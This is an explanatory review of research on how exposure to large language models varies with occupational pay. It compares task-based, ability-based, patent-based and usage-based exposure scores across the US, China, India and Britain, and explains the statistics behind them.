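# Do language models threaten high-paid specialised work more than routine and hazardous work? The evidence on exposure and wages

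## The claim and what is needed to test it

Large language models are programs that learn from huge collections of text to write prose and code, answer questions and summarise documents. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 introduced them to the general public, and economists soon began to estimate which occupations they would affect most. Many of these estimates rank lawyers, analysts and programmers among the most affected, and cooks and dishwashers among the least.

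They have led to a broader claim that language models threaten well-paid, specialised workers more than people in repetitive or dangerous jobs. In *Generative AI, the American worker, and the future of work*, Kinder, de Souza Briggs and colleagues (2024) gave a typical version of the contrast behind this claim. They wrote that earlier automation mainly affected routine blue-collar work, while generative AI (systems that produce text, code or images) is likely to disrupt cognitive and nonroutine tasks, especially in middle- to higher-paid professions. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, makes much the same distinction between robots and generative AI.

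The word "threaten" combines three claims. The first is that exposure, the degree to which AI could speed up or do an occupation's tasks, rises with pay. The second is that exposure leads to lost pay or lost jobs. The third is that specialists lose more than people in routine or hazardous work. Testing the first claim requires task ratings and wage data. Testing the second requires records of pay and employment over several years and an estimate of what would have happened without language models. Testing the third requires all of these for both groups.

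The same data can show that better-paid workers are more exposed to language models without showing that they are losing jobs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in March 2026 that workers in the most exposed quarter earned 47% more on average than workers with no exposure, but it found no systematic rise in unemployment among highly exposed workers since late 2022.

### Exposure, automation, augmentation and displacement

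Much of the confusion comes from treating exposure as a forecast of job loss. In *GPTs are GPTs*, Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) counted a task as exposed if a language model, or software built on one, could at least halve the time a person needs to do it without lowering the quality. They found that higher-paid occupations were generally more exposed, and many later studies reuse their scores. But they did not try to distinguish time savings that help workers from those that make workers unnecessary.

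Economists call it automation when a machine takes over a task, and augmentation when it makes the person doing the work more productive. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Technological Change*, Autor (2022) gives the photocopier as an example of automation, because it replaced people who duplicated documents by hand. His example of augmentation is the spreadsheet, which let financial analysts do faster and deeper analysis. He adds that the spreadsheet may also have automated the work of routine bookkeepers, so one technology can augment some workers while automating the work of others.

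Displacement is the loss of jobs, hours or pay because AI does work that people did. Automation doesn't always cause it, because automating some of a worker's tasks can make the remaining ones more valuable. A statistician, for example, is worth more with a computer than without one. Displacement can also happen when AI augments workers. If a better tool let one analyst do the work of three, and clients wanted no more analysis than before, two analysts would be out of work.

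### Jobs as bundles of tasks

The older pattern in this contrast comes from research on computers. In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) tried to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also employed more college graduates. They treated a job as a series of tasks, such as moving an object, doing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy, and asked which of these a computer could perform.

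They called a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed instructions. The Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards, already worked this way. Other tasks are hard to program because nobody can write down the rules. Most adults can drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but they can't say exactly how. The philosopher Michael Polanyi had made the general point that people know more than they can tell.

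Tasks can be routine or nonroutine, and manual or cognitive, which gives four categories. The table places one occupation in each category based on its main tasks, and shows the effect that Autor and colleagues expected computers to have.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| **Cognitive** | Bookkeeper (record-keeping, calculation): computers replace much of the work | Physician (diagnosis): computers make the worker more productive |
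| **Manual** | Assembly-line worker (repetitive assembly): machines replace much of the work | Truck driver (driving in traffic): little effect either way |

Clerical workers such as bookkeepers, cashiers and telephone operators handle information by fixed procedures, so their work is routine and cognitive. Cleaning is manual and nonroutine. Autor points out that a hotel cleaner can safely throw away a soda can found on the floor, but a perfume bottle in the same spot probably fell there by accident. "Routine" and "manual" therefore mean different things, and a comparison of specialists with "routine workers" may give different results depending on whether those workers are clerks or assemblers.

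Computers raised the pay of specialists essentially by making their inputs cheaper. A lawyer with a comprehensive search tool does better research, and a manager with timely market data makes better decisions. Autor and colleagues model this by treating computers, C, as perfect substitutes for routine labour, R, with both working alongside nonroutine labour, N. If routine and nonroutine tasks carry equal weight, output is √((R + C) × N). Routine workers can't charge more than it costs to have a computer do the same work, so their wage falls in step with the price of computing. If that price halves while N stays fixed, firms buy computers until R + C is four times as large. The routine wage then halves and the nonroutine wage doubles. Some workers in the model respond by moving into nonroutine tasks, but this doesn't narrow the gap, because firms buy still more computers to match, which keeps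 both wages at the levels set by the price of computing.

American data fit the model fairly well. The average job in 1960 was set at the 50th percentile for each kind of task. By 1998, the average job was at about the 59th percentile of the 1960 distribution for nonroutine analytic tasks and the 44th for routine cognitive ones. By the paper's calculation, shifts in tasks could explain 60% of the estimated growth in relative demand for college-educated labour between 1970 and 1998.

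Later work reviewed by Autor found that employment grew in high-paid and low-paid occupations and shrank in middle-paid production, clerical and sales jobs. Computers had little effect on low-paid service work, and its pay stayed low because most adults can learn it quickly. Between 1979 and 2017, the real weekly earnings of American men with postgraduate degrees rose by 43%, while those of men without a high school diploma fell by 25%. Autor attributes this widening gap partly to technology and partly to weaker unions, lower real minimum wages and foreign trade.

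### Why economists expected a reversal

All of this depended on computers needing explicit rules. In May 2022, some months before ChatGPT's release, Autor argued that AI removes that requirement. In his example, any written definition of a chair will wrongly exclude stools or wrongly include tables, but a program trained on enough labelled pictures learns to recognise chairs without a stated rule. The difficulty of stating rules had protected diagnosis, legal writing and management from computers, and that protection weakens if a machine can learn such work from examples.

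Autor gave three reasons why AI would be slow to reach physical service work: robots that can cope with cluttered human surroundings improve more slowly than software, low wages make replacing people less worthwhile, and in care work and similar jobs customers pay partly for personal attention.

He thought that AI might do the main tasks of people with a bachelor's degree and no postgraduate training, but he did not predict that the best-paid would lose. He thought the most skilled would keep gaining from AI, a judgement that depended on his belief that artificial general intelligence was decades away. Educated workers have lost an advantage before, since high school graduates around 1900 were an educational elite who earned substantial premiums as bookkeepers and clerks, and the diploma has since lost much of its market value.

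Webb (2019), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on the Labor Market*, expected something similar, based on how far the wording of patents overlaps with the wording of job tasks. By this measure, low-wage jobs were most exposed to robots, middle-wage jobs to software and high-wage jobs to AI. In a later version of the paper, Webb found that occupations exposed to software and robots had lost employment and wages, and projected that if AI followed the same course, it would narrow the gap between earners at the 90th and 10th percentiles but leave the top 1% unaffected. This projection explicitly assumes that exposure to AI will lead to losses as exposure to software and robots did, though those technologies mostly did different work.

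*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (Steele and Cruz, 2026) shows the reversal by comparing six exposure measures with salaries. The oldest, a 2017 score by Frey and Osborne that extrapolates partly from earlier automation, falls steeply as salaries rise. A 2018 score for machine learning shows no relationship with salaries, and the four newest scores rise with them. The newer scores differ in method as well as in the technology they rate, so the reversal can't be attributed entirely to AI itself.

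### Where the numbers come from

Nearly every American exposure score starts from O\*NET, a database funded by the US Department of Labor that describes each occupation by the knowledge, skills and abilities it requires and the tasks people do in it. According to O\*NET OnLine's *O\*NET Overview*, the database has more than 19,000 task statements, which are grouped into over 2,000 detailed work activities and then into 41 general ones. The level a researcher picks matters because occupations that share an activity may carry it out differently. Gambling cage workers and online merchants share the activity of executing financial transactions, but Eloundou and colleagues note that cage workers would be expected to do it in person and online merchants entirely on a computer.

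O\*NET also rates working conditions, which the four cells leave out. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (Yu, 2026) uses 21 of these ratings, including exposure to hazards, outdoor work, repetitive motion, machine-set pace and freedom to make decisions. Yu warns against grouping the last three as "dull", because repeating a movement all day differs from having no say over one's tasks. The ratings are averages for whole occupations, so they don't show how conditions vary between workplaces.

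The wage data come from a Bureau of Labor Statistics survey of employers that covers about 830 occupations. The bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) reports that the average American wage in May 2025 was $69,770. Construction and extraction workers averaged $65,360, only about 6% less, so hazardous work is not necessarily low-paid.

To join the two sources, researchers average the exposure scores of O\*NET's finer occupations within each category used for wages. Each occupation then has one exposure score and one wage, so the data don't show differences between two people with the same job title. A more basic doubt is whether a list of tasks captures a job at all. Eloundou and colleagues concede that if it doesn't, their analysis "would largely be invalidated".

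### Reading the statistics

Most of the evidence that exposure rises with pay consists of correlation coefficients, which range from −1 to 1. A coefficient is 1 when all the points lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and near 0 when there is no straight-line relationship. Here are five invented occupations, with exposure given as the share of tasks that AI could speed up.

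| Occupation | Pay | Exposure |
|---|---|---|
| A | $30,000 | 10% |
| B | $40,000 | 30% |
| C | $50,000 | 20% |
| D | $60,000 | 50% |
| E | $70,000 | 40% |

Average pay is $50,000 and average exposure is 30%. Multiplying each occupation's distance from average pay (in thousands of dollars) by its distance from average exposure (in percentage points) gives 400, 0, 0, 200 and 200, which add up to 800. The sum would be 1,000 if the points had the same spread but lay exactly on an upward-sloping line, so the correlation is 800/1,000, or 0.8.

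The standard deviation measures that spread and is roughly the typical distance from the average. Here it is about $14,100 for pay and 14.1 points for exposure. With a correlation of 0.8, an occupation one standard deviation higher in pay is 0.8 standard deviations, or about 11 points, higher in exposure along the best-fitting line. Researchers often restate scores in standard deviations to compare measures built on different scales. Steele and Cruz had to do this because one of their measures ran from 0 to 0.73 and another from 2.83 to 3.91.

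If E's pay rises to $170,000 and nothing else changes, the correlation drops to 0.50, because one very high salary has a large effect on the fitted line. A rank correlation (often called Spearman's) uses only each occupation's rank, from first to fifth, so it stays at 0.8.

The real figures are lower than the invented ones. Across 767 American occupations, *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.417 between exposure to language models and the logarithm of the average wage, which limits the influence of very high salaries. The rank correlation is 0.484. Better-paid occupations therefore tend to be more exposed, but there are many exceptions, and a straight line accounts for about 17% of the variation in exposure between occupations (0.417 squared).

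The exceptions are easy to miss in a binned scatterplot, the usual chart in this literature. It sorts occupations by one of the two quantities, divides them into groups and plots a single average for each group. When the same 767 occupations are sorted into ten groups by wage, average exposure rises from 0.182 in the lowest-paid group to 0.501 in the ninth, then falls to 0.446 in the best-paid. Averaging removes the spread within each group, so the ten points make the relationship look much tighter than 0.417.

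None of these figures can show that AI changed anybody's pay. To test that, many studies use difference-in-differences, which compares the change over time in an affected group with the change in a less affected one. If unemployment rises from 3% to 4% among exposed workers and from 5% to 5.5% among the rest, the estimated effect is half a percentage point. Anthropic used this method to compare the workers it classed as most exposed with those it classed as unexposed, before and after ChatGPT's release, and found a difference indistinguishable from zero. It estimated that the data could have revealed a difference of about one percentage point.

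The method assumes that, without AI, unemployment would have changed by the same amount in both groups. But the groups can diverge for reasons unrelated to AI. During the COVID-19 pandemic, unemployment rose much more among the unexposed workers, who are more likely to have in-person jobs. The method also measures only the difference between the groups, so it would miss any rise in unemployment that AI caused equally in both.

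## Ratings of what language models could do

Most of the evidence that exposure rises with pay comes from estimates by people or language models, who read short descriptions of work and judged how much a model could help with it. The estimates were not based on timing workers with and without a model. Many studies use two of the resulting scores, the beta score of Eloundou and colleagues and AI Occupational Exposure (AIOE). Both scores increase from low-paid to high-paid occupations, but how steeply they rise, and where they stop rising, depends a good deal on what the researchers asked their raters.

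### How the beta score works

Eloundou and colleagues started from 19,265 tasks in O\*NET, across 1,016 occupations, together with 2,087 detailed work activities. Raters had to imagine a worker of average skill with a laptop and OpenAI's most powerful language model. The model could take in up to 2,000 words and had no facts from the past year unless the user supplied them. Raters then classified each task or activity.

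| Class | Condition | Example from the instructions | Weight in beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model doesn't halve the time, or it lowers the quality | An inspector adjusts or repairs faulty products | 0 |
| E1 | The model alone at least halves the time at equal quality | A computer scientist applies theory to create new technology | 1 |
| E2 | The model alone doesn't halve the time, but software built on it could | An allergist prescribes medication | 0.5 |

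Quality counts as equal if the person receiving the work wouldn't notice or care that a model had helped. Raters could also label a task E3 if it needed a system able to read or create images, and the researchers merged E3 with E2.

These standards are generous in some respects and strict in others. E2 requires only software that is "easy to imagine", and the allergist's task qualifies even though the instructions say that a person must still make the final decision. Tasks that need a lot of personal contact go into E0 however much a model might help, as does a task that a model would shorten by only 40%. The researchers call the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary" and say they chose it partly because raters could interpret it easily.

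The researchers labelled the activities that clearly need strength or dexterity. Contractors who had previously reviewed the output of OpenAI's models labelled the rest, mostly without knowing which occupations an activity came from. An early version of GPT-4 also rated every task, and was told the occupation. The researchers had adjusted its instructions to bring its answers closer to a sample of human labels, so its agreement with the human raters is weaker evidence than it looks. GPT-4 and the human raters often differed on single tasks, but much less on whole occupations. Eloundou and colleagues concede that their raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, which may have biased their judgements of unfamiliar work.

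Each occupation has three exposure scores. Alpha is the share of its tasks rated E1. Beta is alpha plus half the share rated E2, to allow for the extra investment that software needs. Zeta, which later papers call gamma, is alpha plus the whole share rated E2.

Suppose an occupation has five equally important tasks, of which two are E1, two are E2 and one is E0. Alpha is 2/5, or 0.4. Beta is (2 + 0.5 × 2)/5, or 0.6. Zeta is (2 + 2)/5, or 0.8.

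Different kinds of jobs can share the same beta. If a job has three E1 tasks and two E0 tasks, alpha, beta and zeta all equal 0.6, and a plain chatbot provides all of the benefit. If it has one E1 task and four E2 tasks, beta is still 0.6, but alpha is 0.2 and zeta is 1, because the benefit on four of the five tasks depends on software that somebody has to build. Even in an occupation with a beta of 1, AI might only halve the working time, so a beta of 0.6 does not mean that AI can do 60% of the job.

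O\*NET labels some tasks as core and others as supplemental, and the researchers gave core tasks double weight in many of their calculations. If the E0 task in the example were core and the other four supplemental, beta would fall from 0.6 to 3/6, or 0.5. Weighting tasks by O\*NET's importance ratings made little difference to the overall findings, but leaving them out produces some odd scores. Barbers, for example, score fairly high, presumably because cutting hair then counts for no more than the paperwork.

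In the human ratings, the average occupation had an alpha of 0.14, a beta of 0.30 and a zeta of 0.46. Most of the exposure the raters saw in 2023 therefore depended on additional software. In the version published in *Science* in 2024, Eloundou and colleagues likewise estimated that language models with simple interfaces could affect more than half the tasks in about 1.8% of jobs, and that likely software developments raise that share to just over 46%.

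### What the beta score shows about pay

Eloundou and colleagues plotted beta against wages and found that exposure rose with pay in both the human and the GPT-4 ratings, though slightly less in the human ratings. The correlation of about 0.42 given earlier comes from this family of scores. A breakdown by Job Zone, O\*NET's grouping of occupations by the preparation they require, shows where the rise occurs.

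| Preparation | Example occupations | Typical pay | Human alpha | Human beta | GPT-4 alpha | GPT-4 beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 3 months | Dishwashers, food preparation workers | $30,230 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| 3–12 months | Tellers, customer service representatives | $38,215 | 0.07 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 1–2 years | Electricians, medical assistants | $54,815 | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
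| 2–4 years | Database administrators, graphic designers | $77,345 | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.51 |
| Over 4 years | Lawyers, pharmacists | $81,980 | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.45 |

Beta rises steeply with the preparation a job needs, up to jobs that typically need a bachelor's degree, and then dips slightly for jobs that need the most. The most specialised workers are therefore highly exposed, though slightly less than those in bachelor's-level jobs.

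GPT-4 rated jobs needing over four years of preparation about as exposed to a plain chatbot (an alpha of 0.13) as jobs needing less than a year (0.12). In its ratings, nearly all of the difference between the two groups' beta scores comes from E2 tasks, which depend on software that raters had to imagine. The human raters, however, gave the two groups clearly different alphas, 0.23 for the jobs needing more preparation and 0.07 for those needing less.

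The researchers say that there are "numerous" low-paid occupations with high exposure and well-paid ones with low exposure. Jobs that typically require some college but no degree pay about $41,000, yet GPT-4 gave them an average beta of 0.53, slightly above the 0.51 for jobs requiring a bachelor's degree, which pay about $78,000. Below graduate level, better pay can go with much less exposure. Jobs entered through an apprenticeship pay about $56,000 and have a human-rated beta of only 0.04, while jobs that need only short on-the-job training pay about $33,000 and score 0.21. Another 34 occupations had no exposed tasks by any measure, including dishwashers, stonemasons and mine roof bolters, but also professional athletes.

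The link between exposure and the skills an occupation requires is also mixed. Programming and writing went with higher exposure, while science and critical thinking went with lower exposure after controlling for the other skills. This complicates the account that Daniel Rock, a co-author of the paper, gave to Knowledge at Wharton, his business school's publication. He said language models were much more likely to affect knowledge workers, among whom he listed scientists. Some scientists do have high exposure scores, but being affected by language models does not necessarily mean being threatened by them.

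Eloundou and colleagues also tried to predict the exposure score beta from older measures of automation and routine work. Together these measures account for about 71% of the variation in the human-rated score across roughly 680 occupations, and adding salary barely changes that figure. With GPT-4's ratings, salary still has a small positive association with exposure after accounting for these measures. Exposure therefore seems to rise with pay mainly because well-paid jobs involve more of the kinds of work that the raters considered exposed.

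### AIOE and its language-model version

AIOE is based on human abilities rather than tasks. Felten, Raj and Seamans first published it before ChatGPT existed, then adapted it to language models in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?* (2023). The original covers ten AI applications, such as image recognition, translation, speech recognition and strategy games, and 52 abilities from O\*NET, such as oral comprehension, inductive reasoning and arm-hand steadiness. According to Steele and Cruz, 2,000 Americans (200 for each application), recruited through the crowd-work site Mechanical Turk, judged whether the application could be used for each ability.

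Adding up an ability's ten relatedness scores gives its exposure, A. Each occupation then gets a weighted average over the 52 abilities:

AIOE = Σ(A × L × I) / Σ(L × I)

Here L is how prevalent the ability is in the occupation and I is how important it is. Suppose there were only two abilities, written comprehension with an exposure of 0.8 and arm-hand steadiness with 0.1. If L × I in an office job is 12 for comprehension and 3 for steadiness, the job scores (0.8 × 12 + 0.1 × 3)/15, or 0.66. A manual job with these two values swapped scores 0.24.

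For the language-model version, Felten and colleagues gave language modelling a weight of 1 and the other nine applications a weight of 0. The new scores correlate at 0.979 with the originals, so the ranking published in March 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, was almost the same as the earlier one for AI in general.

The order at the very top did change. Genetic counsellors, financial examiners and actuaries lead the original list, while telemarketers lead the new one, followed mainly by university teachers of subjects such as literature, history and law. Telemarketing is a low-paid job, and the researchers say a model could either give telemarketers useful prompts during a call or replace them with bots. The score doesn't distinguish between these outcomes.

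Felten and colleagues matched 708 occupations to official wages for 2021 and sorted them by exposure into 20 bins of about 35 occupations each. They plotted each bin's average exposure against its average wage and described the relationship as a strong positive correlation.

AIOE has the steepest wage gradient of the six measures that Steele and Cruz plotted against salary. They attribute this to the high exposure it assigns to verbal and explanatory abilities, which lawyers and teachers use constantly. Because the score is an average, it falls when a job depends on strength or dexterity, so it largely separates desk work from physical work. It doesn't account for whether a model performs the job well or who is allowed to do it. Judges, for instance, appear in the top 20 of both versions.

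### China, India and Britain

Both scores rely on American descriptions of work, and a job with the same title may involve different tasks elsewhere. China's official classification describes occupations without listing separate tasks, so *Large Language Models at Work in China's Labor Market* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) rated whole occupations. GPT-4 and two Chinese models, GLM and InternLM, each rated every occupation eight times from its description. The researchers averaged the results for 1,606 occupations, using the same weights as beta. Experts in economics and AI separately estimated how much labour language models could save in broader occupational groups, and their estimates correlated at 0.65 with the models' scores.

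Pay data came from more than 800 million job openings advertised online between 2017 and 2022. Better-paid occupations again had higher exposure, as did occupations with a larger experience premium, the additional pay that employers offer for experience. Chen and colleagues suggest that language models can learn things that people otherwise learn only on the job, which could make experience less valuable. This is a prediction, since almost all the advertisements appeared before ChatGPT was released. The researchers also can't say how well online advertisements represent Chinese hiring as a whole.

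They then used the models to score five kinds of work. Nonroutine analytical work scored as the most exposed, which fits the reversal economists had expected after computers. Routine manual work also scored fairly high, while interpersonal work and nonroutine physical work scored lower. The result for routine manual work looks like the least secure of the Chinese findings. It is hard to reconcile with the paper's own industry scores, which are low for manufacturing and mining, and it conflicts with the American ratings, in which beta falls as the routine manual content of a job increases.

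In *The Privilege of Exposure*, Mishra (2026) added AIOE, beta and a score from the International Labour Organization (ILO) to India's 2025 labour force survey. The ILO score uses Polish task data, surveys of workers and expert assessments, so it can be used to check the two American scores. Among about 45,800 salaried graduates, those in occupations one standard deviation higher on AIOE earned about 22% more (20.0 log points in the paper), after adjusting for age, sex, district and similar factors. For beta the difference was about 20% (18.4 log points).

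The ILO score rates how far generative AI could automate an occupation. Earnings first rise with the score, then fall among the most exposed occupations, which are largely clerical. Mishra estimates that the turning point is about one standard deviation above the average occupation. A measure that gives its highest scores to clerks will show a weaker wage gradient than one that gives them to lawyers and lecturers.

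The link between AIOE and pay also varies along the earnings scale. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure is associated with 13.5 log points more pay at the 10th percentile of earnings, about 32 near the 40th and about 14 at the 90th. Mishra explains that graduates can reach top earnings through exposed jobs, such as software development, or through unexposed ones, such as medicine and senior management.

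Low exposure in India is often a sign of disadvantage. The Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes are officially recognised groups that have long faced discrimination. About a quarter of employed graduates from the Scheduled Castes and a third of those from the Scheduled Tribes work in farming or elementary jobs with almost no exposure. A graduate who works as a building labourer is unlikely to lose work to a language model, but has already missed out on the better-paid jobs that it might affect. The pay comparison leaves out many people in this position because it covers only regular salaried employees.

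In Britain, *Nine Raters, One Index* (Henseke, Davies and colleagues, 2026) used ratings from nine newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The models rated 44 work activities separately in each of 25 occupational groups, with a threshold of 25% of task time instead of 50%. The researchers then weighted these ratings by how important 5,784 surveyed workers said each activity was in their own job. Two people in the same occupation can therefore have different scores, which O\*NET averages don't allow.

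Henseke and colleagues report exposure by skill level, which is related to pay but isn't the same thing. Senior managers, professionals and technicians are on average at the 69th percentile of exposure, and junior managers, associate professionals and clerical workers are at the 65th. Exposure drops to the 29th percentile for skilled trades, personal services and sales, and to the 14th for machine operatives, workers in elementary occupations and customer service staff.

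This looks more like a divide between office work and other work than a steady slope. Two of the nine models even rated the second group very slightly above the first. All nine rated physical strength and stamina as the least exposed activities and consistently placed reading and writing long documents near the top, but their estimates of how many jobs are highly exposed varied widely.

### Why older measures point the other way

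The rising gradient appears in several countries, but not in all six measures Steele and Cruz compared. Their comparison covers up to 872 American occupations and uses median salaries from 2022. Three of the measures are beta, AIOE and Webb's score. The others are a 2018 score by Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock, who later worked on beta; the 2017 score by Carl Frey and Michael Osborne; and Steele and Cruz's own.

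| Measure | What it measures | Exposure as salary rises | Two highest-scoring occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steele and Cruz | Use of Claude and ChatGPT for an occupation's work | Rises | Database warehouse specialist, business intelligence analyst |
| Eloundou and colleagues | GPT-4's view of how far a model could complete each task | Rises | Telephone operator, telemarketer |
| Felten and colleagues | Links between AI applications and human abilities | Rises most steeply | Genetic counsellor, financial examiner |
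| Webb | Overlap between AI patents and task descriptions | Rises | Wastewater treatment operator, civil engineering technician |
| Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock | Suitability of activities for machine learning | No relationship | Mechanical drafter, mortician |
| Frey and Osborne | Probability of automating the whole job | Falls steeply | Telemarketer, insurance underwriter |

The score used here from Eloundou and colleagues is their automation score, which is separate from beta, their measure of whether a language model could save time on a task. For the automation score, GPT-4 rated how much of each task a language model could complete, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. The two scores have a correlation of about 0.94 across tasks, so they rank tasks in almost the same order. The ratings are therefore a poor guide to which jobs AI would assist and which it would take over.

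Webb extracted verb-object pairs from the titles of AI patents and looked for similar pairs in about 18,000 O\*NET task descriptions. His measure depends on what inventors patent, and Steele and Cruz point out that inventors are more likely to patent hardware than a new way of using a chatbot. This helps to explain why wastewater operators rank at the top of his measure. Exposure is high in engineering and applied science, which tend to pay well, and in physical work that generally pays less. Exposure rises only modestly with job complexity.

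Brynjolfsson, Mitchell and Rock asked people on a crowd-work site to rate 2,069 work activities on 23 equally weighted questions about suitability for machine learning. Activities scored higher if they were routine and had plenty of data, and lower if mistakes would have serious consequences. This lowers the scores of surgeons, pilots and others with heavy responsibilities, who are often well paid, and raises the scores of some lower-paid office workers whose work is routine. These effects could easily cancel out any increase in the scores of analytical jobs from having plenty of data. The scores also vary little, with a standard deviation of 0.11 on a scale from 1 to 5, so small differences in how people answered could change the ranking considerably.

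Frey and Osborne rated whole occupations instead of tasks, and did not use language models. They labelled 70 occupations by hand as fully automatable or not, then trained a statistical model to predict those labels from nine O\*NET ratings of things that were difficult for machines. These include negotiation, persuasion, caring for others, originality, manual dexterity and work in awkward positions. The model then estimated a probability of automation for 702 occupations. Managers and scientists score low because their jobs require persuasion or originality, and clerks and machine operators score high because theirs require little of either.

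The steep fall in exposure as salaries rise thus follows largely from an assumption about what computers couldn't do. Generative AI weakens part of that assumption, since people now use it for writing and design. Frey and Osborne's scores and the GPT-4 automation scores both put telemarketers among the two most exposed occupations, though the two sets are otherwise uncorrelated.

Steele and Cruz also averaged five of the six measures, leaving out Frey and Osborne's as an outlier. Average exposure still rises modestly with salary, but the best-paid occupations, mostly doctors and chief executives, are near the middle in exposure. Averaging may account for some of this, because an occupation that ranks high on one measure and low on another gets an average near the middle. But the beta score also dips for the jobs that require the most preparation, and Mishra found that India's well-paid but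 unexposed workers include doctors and senior managers.

Healthcare has the most occupations with above-median pay and below-median exposure. Across levels of training, this combination is most common in jobs that typically require an associate degree or training in a skilled trade, such as dental hygienist and plumber. Average exposure is highest in jobs that require a bachelor's degree. Going by these averages, the typical highly exposed worker is a graduate in an office, and the highest earners are not typical of the group.

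### What researchers have re-rated since 2023

The original beta ratings are now a historical record of predictions made by people and an early GPT-4. *AI Exposure Scores* (2026) criticises later work for treating them as a general measure of AI's reach. The ratings apply to a model from early 2023 and an American list of occupations, and they break jobs into separate tasks. The paper argues that these limits compound one another.

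The 2023 instructions asked raters to imagine software that could, for example, summarise documents of more than 2,000 words, look up current facts on the internet, and search an organisation's own files. Chatbots can now do all three, so many E2 tasks would presumably count as E1 today. If all E2 tasks did, beta would equal zeta, and in GPT-4's ratings the gap between jobs needing over four years of preparation and those needing 3–12 months would widen from 0.25 to 0.49. This calculation leaves E0 tasks unchanged, although newer models can probably help with some of those too.

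New ratings are a better test than this kind of arithmetic. *Global Automation Atlas* (2026) rescored O\*NET tasks and found a correlation of 0.54 with GPT-4's earlier scores across 18,739 tasks. The Atlas covers automation more broadly, including physical work, which explains much of the difference. Its overall exposure score correlates at only 0.22 with GPT-4's gamma, but the share of exposure involving technology like large language models correlates at 0.78.

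For Britain, Henseke and colleagues report a rank correlation of about 0.76 between their index and the human-rated scores of Eloundou and colleagues, and of −0.58 between their index and Frey and Osborne's probabilities. The ranking of occupations therefore stayed fairly similar to the one from 2023, despite newer models, a different country and a lower threshold.

*Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) divides American workers into fifths by the median wage of their occupation and compares the average exposure of each fifth under several measures. Exposure rises with pay under all of them. The best-paid and worst-paid fifths both score lower on the paper's new index than on the benchmark, but the gap between them remains substantial, at 0.32 to 0.37 depending on the measure.

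## Records of how people use the models

The scores described so far record what people or language models expected AI to be able to do. Microsoft and Anthropic have also published scores based partly on what users ask chatbots to do. The tendency for exposure to rise with pay nearly disappears in Microsoft's data. It remains in Anthropic's, but Anthropic's score partly depends on the earlier ratings, so the two companies' results can't be compared directly.

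### How Microsoft turned conversations into scores

In *Working with AI*, Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied about 200,000 American conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's free chatbot, from January to September 2024. Half were a random sample of all conversations. The other half came from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. The researchers used these only as a check on success, because people who leave feedback may not be typical.

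They matched each conversation to O\*NET's 332 intermediate work activities, which are more specific than its general activities and broader than its detailed ones. Many occupations share these activities, such as editing written material or resolving computer problems, so one conversation can count towards all of those occupations.

GPT-4o did the matching. It first summarised what the user wanted and what the AI did, wording each summary like an O\*NET activity. It then checked each of the 332 activities for a fit, 20 at a time. The researchers kept the user's goal separate from the AI's action because the two often differ. If someone asks how to repair a laptop and Copilot gives instructions, the user's goal is to resolve a computer problem, while the AI's action is to advise others on technology. In 40% of conversations, the user's goal and the AI's action had no activities in common.

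A conversation that matches four activities counts as a quarter of a conversation for each. Tomlinson and colleagues count an activity as covered if it reaches 0.05% of the total, or roughly 50 conversations in a sample of 100,000. By this measure, 127 of the 332 activities were covered as user goals and 87 as AI actions. An activity far above the threshold counts no more than one just over it, which limits the influence of the topics Bing's users asked about most.

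An occupation's score for user goals is a sum over its activities:

Score = Σ (covered × completion × scope × weight)

| Term | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | Whether the activity reaches the 0.05% threshold | 0 or 1 |
| Completion | Share of the activity's conversations in which Copilot finished the user's task, as judged by a smaller model | 0 to 1 |
| Scope | Share in which Copilot showed it could help with at least a moderate part of the activity | 0 to 1 |
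| Weight | The activity's share of the occupation, from O\*NET's surveys of workers | Adds up to 1 |

Suppose three activities make up 50%, 30% and 20% of an occupation. The first is covered, with a completion of 0.9 and a scope of 0.5, and adds 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225. The second is also covered, with a completion of 0.8 and a scope of 0.4, and adds 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.4, or 0.096. The third falls below the threshold and adds nothing, so the occupation scores 0.321. The score for AI actions works the same way, except that it leaves out tasks that involve touching or moving objects or people. The AI applicability score is the average of the two scores.

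Each extra point on O\*NET's five-point importance scale doubles a task's weight, so a task rated 5 counts 16 times as much as a task rated 1 if equal shares of workers consider both tasks relevant.

Coverage largely determines the ranking, because it varies from 0.11 to 0.64 across broad occupational groups, while average completion varies only from 0.80 to 0.94. The score therefore mainly reflects whether people use Copilot for a job's activities at all, and much less how well Copilot does them. This is probably an advantage, since the ratings of success are rough. On the six-point scale for scope, the model's ratings differed from people's by an average of 1.06 points for user goals and 1.23 for AI actions. Random guessing would give a difference of about 1.94 points, and two people rating the same conversation differed by about one point.

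The ranking of occupations stays similar under much higher or lower thresholds, but the absolute numbers change greatly. Almost no American workers have half their work covered at a threshold of 1% of conversations, while almost all do at 0.01%. The scores can therefore be used to compare how exposed occupations are, but not to say what share of anyone's job AI can do.

### A weak relationship with pay

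Tomlinson and colleagues found an employment-weighted correlation of only 0.13 between an occupation's AI applicability score and its average wage. A linear relationship with wages would account for less than 2% of the variation in scores.

Yet the same score has a correlation of 0.73 with the human ratings of Eloundou and colleagues, using alpha, the share of tasks that a chatbot alone could speed up, rather than beta. The two results are compatible because a correlation of 0.73 leaves nearly half of the variation unexplained. Usage can broadly match the ratings of which occupations are exposed and still differ from them in ways that weaken the link with pay.

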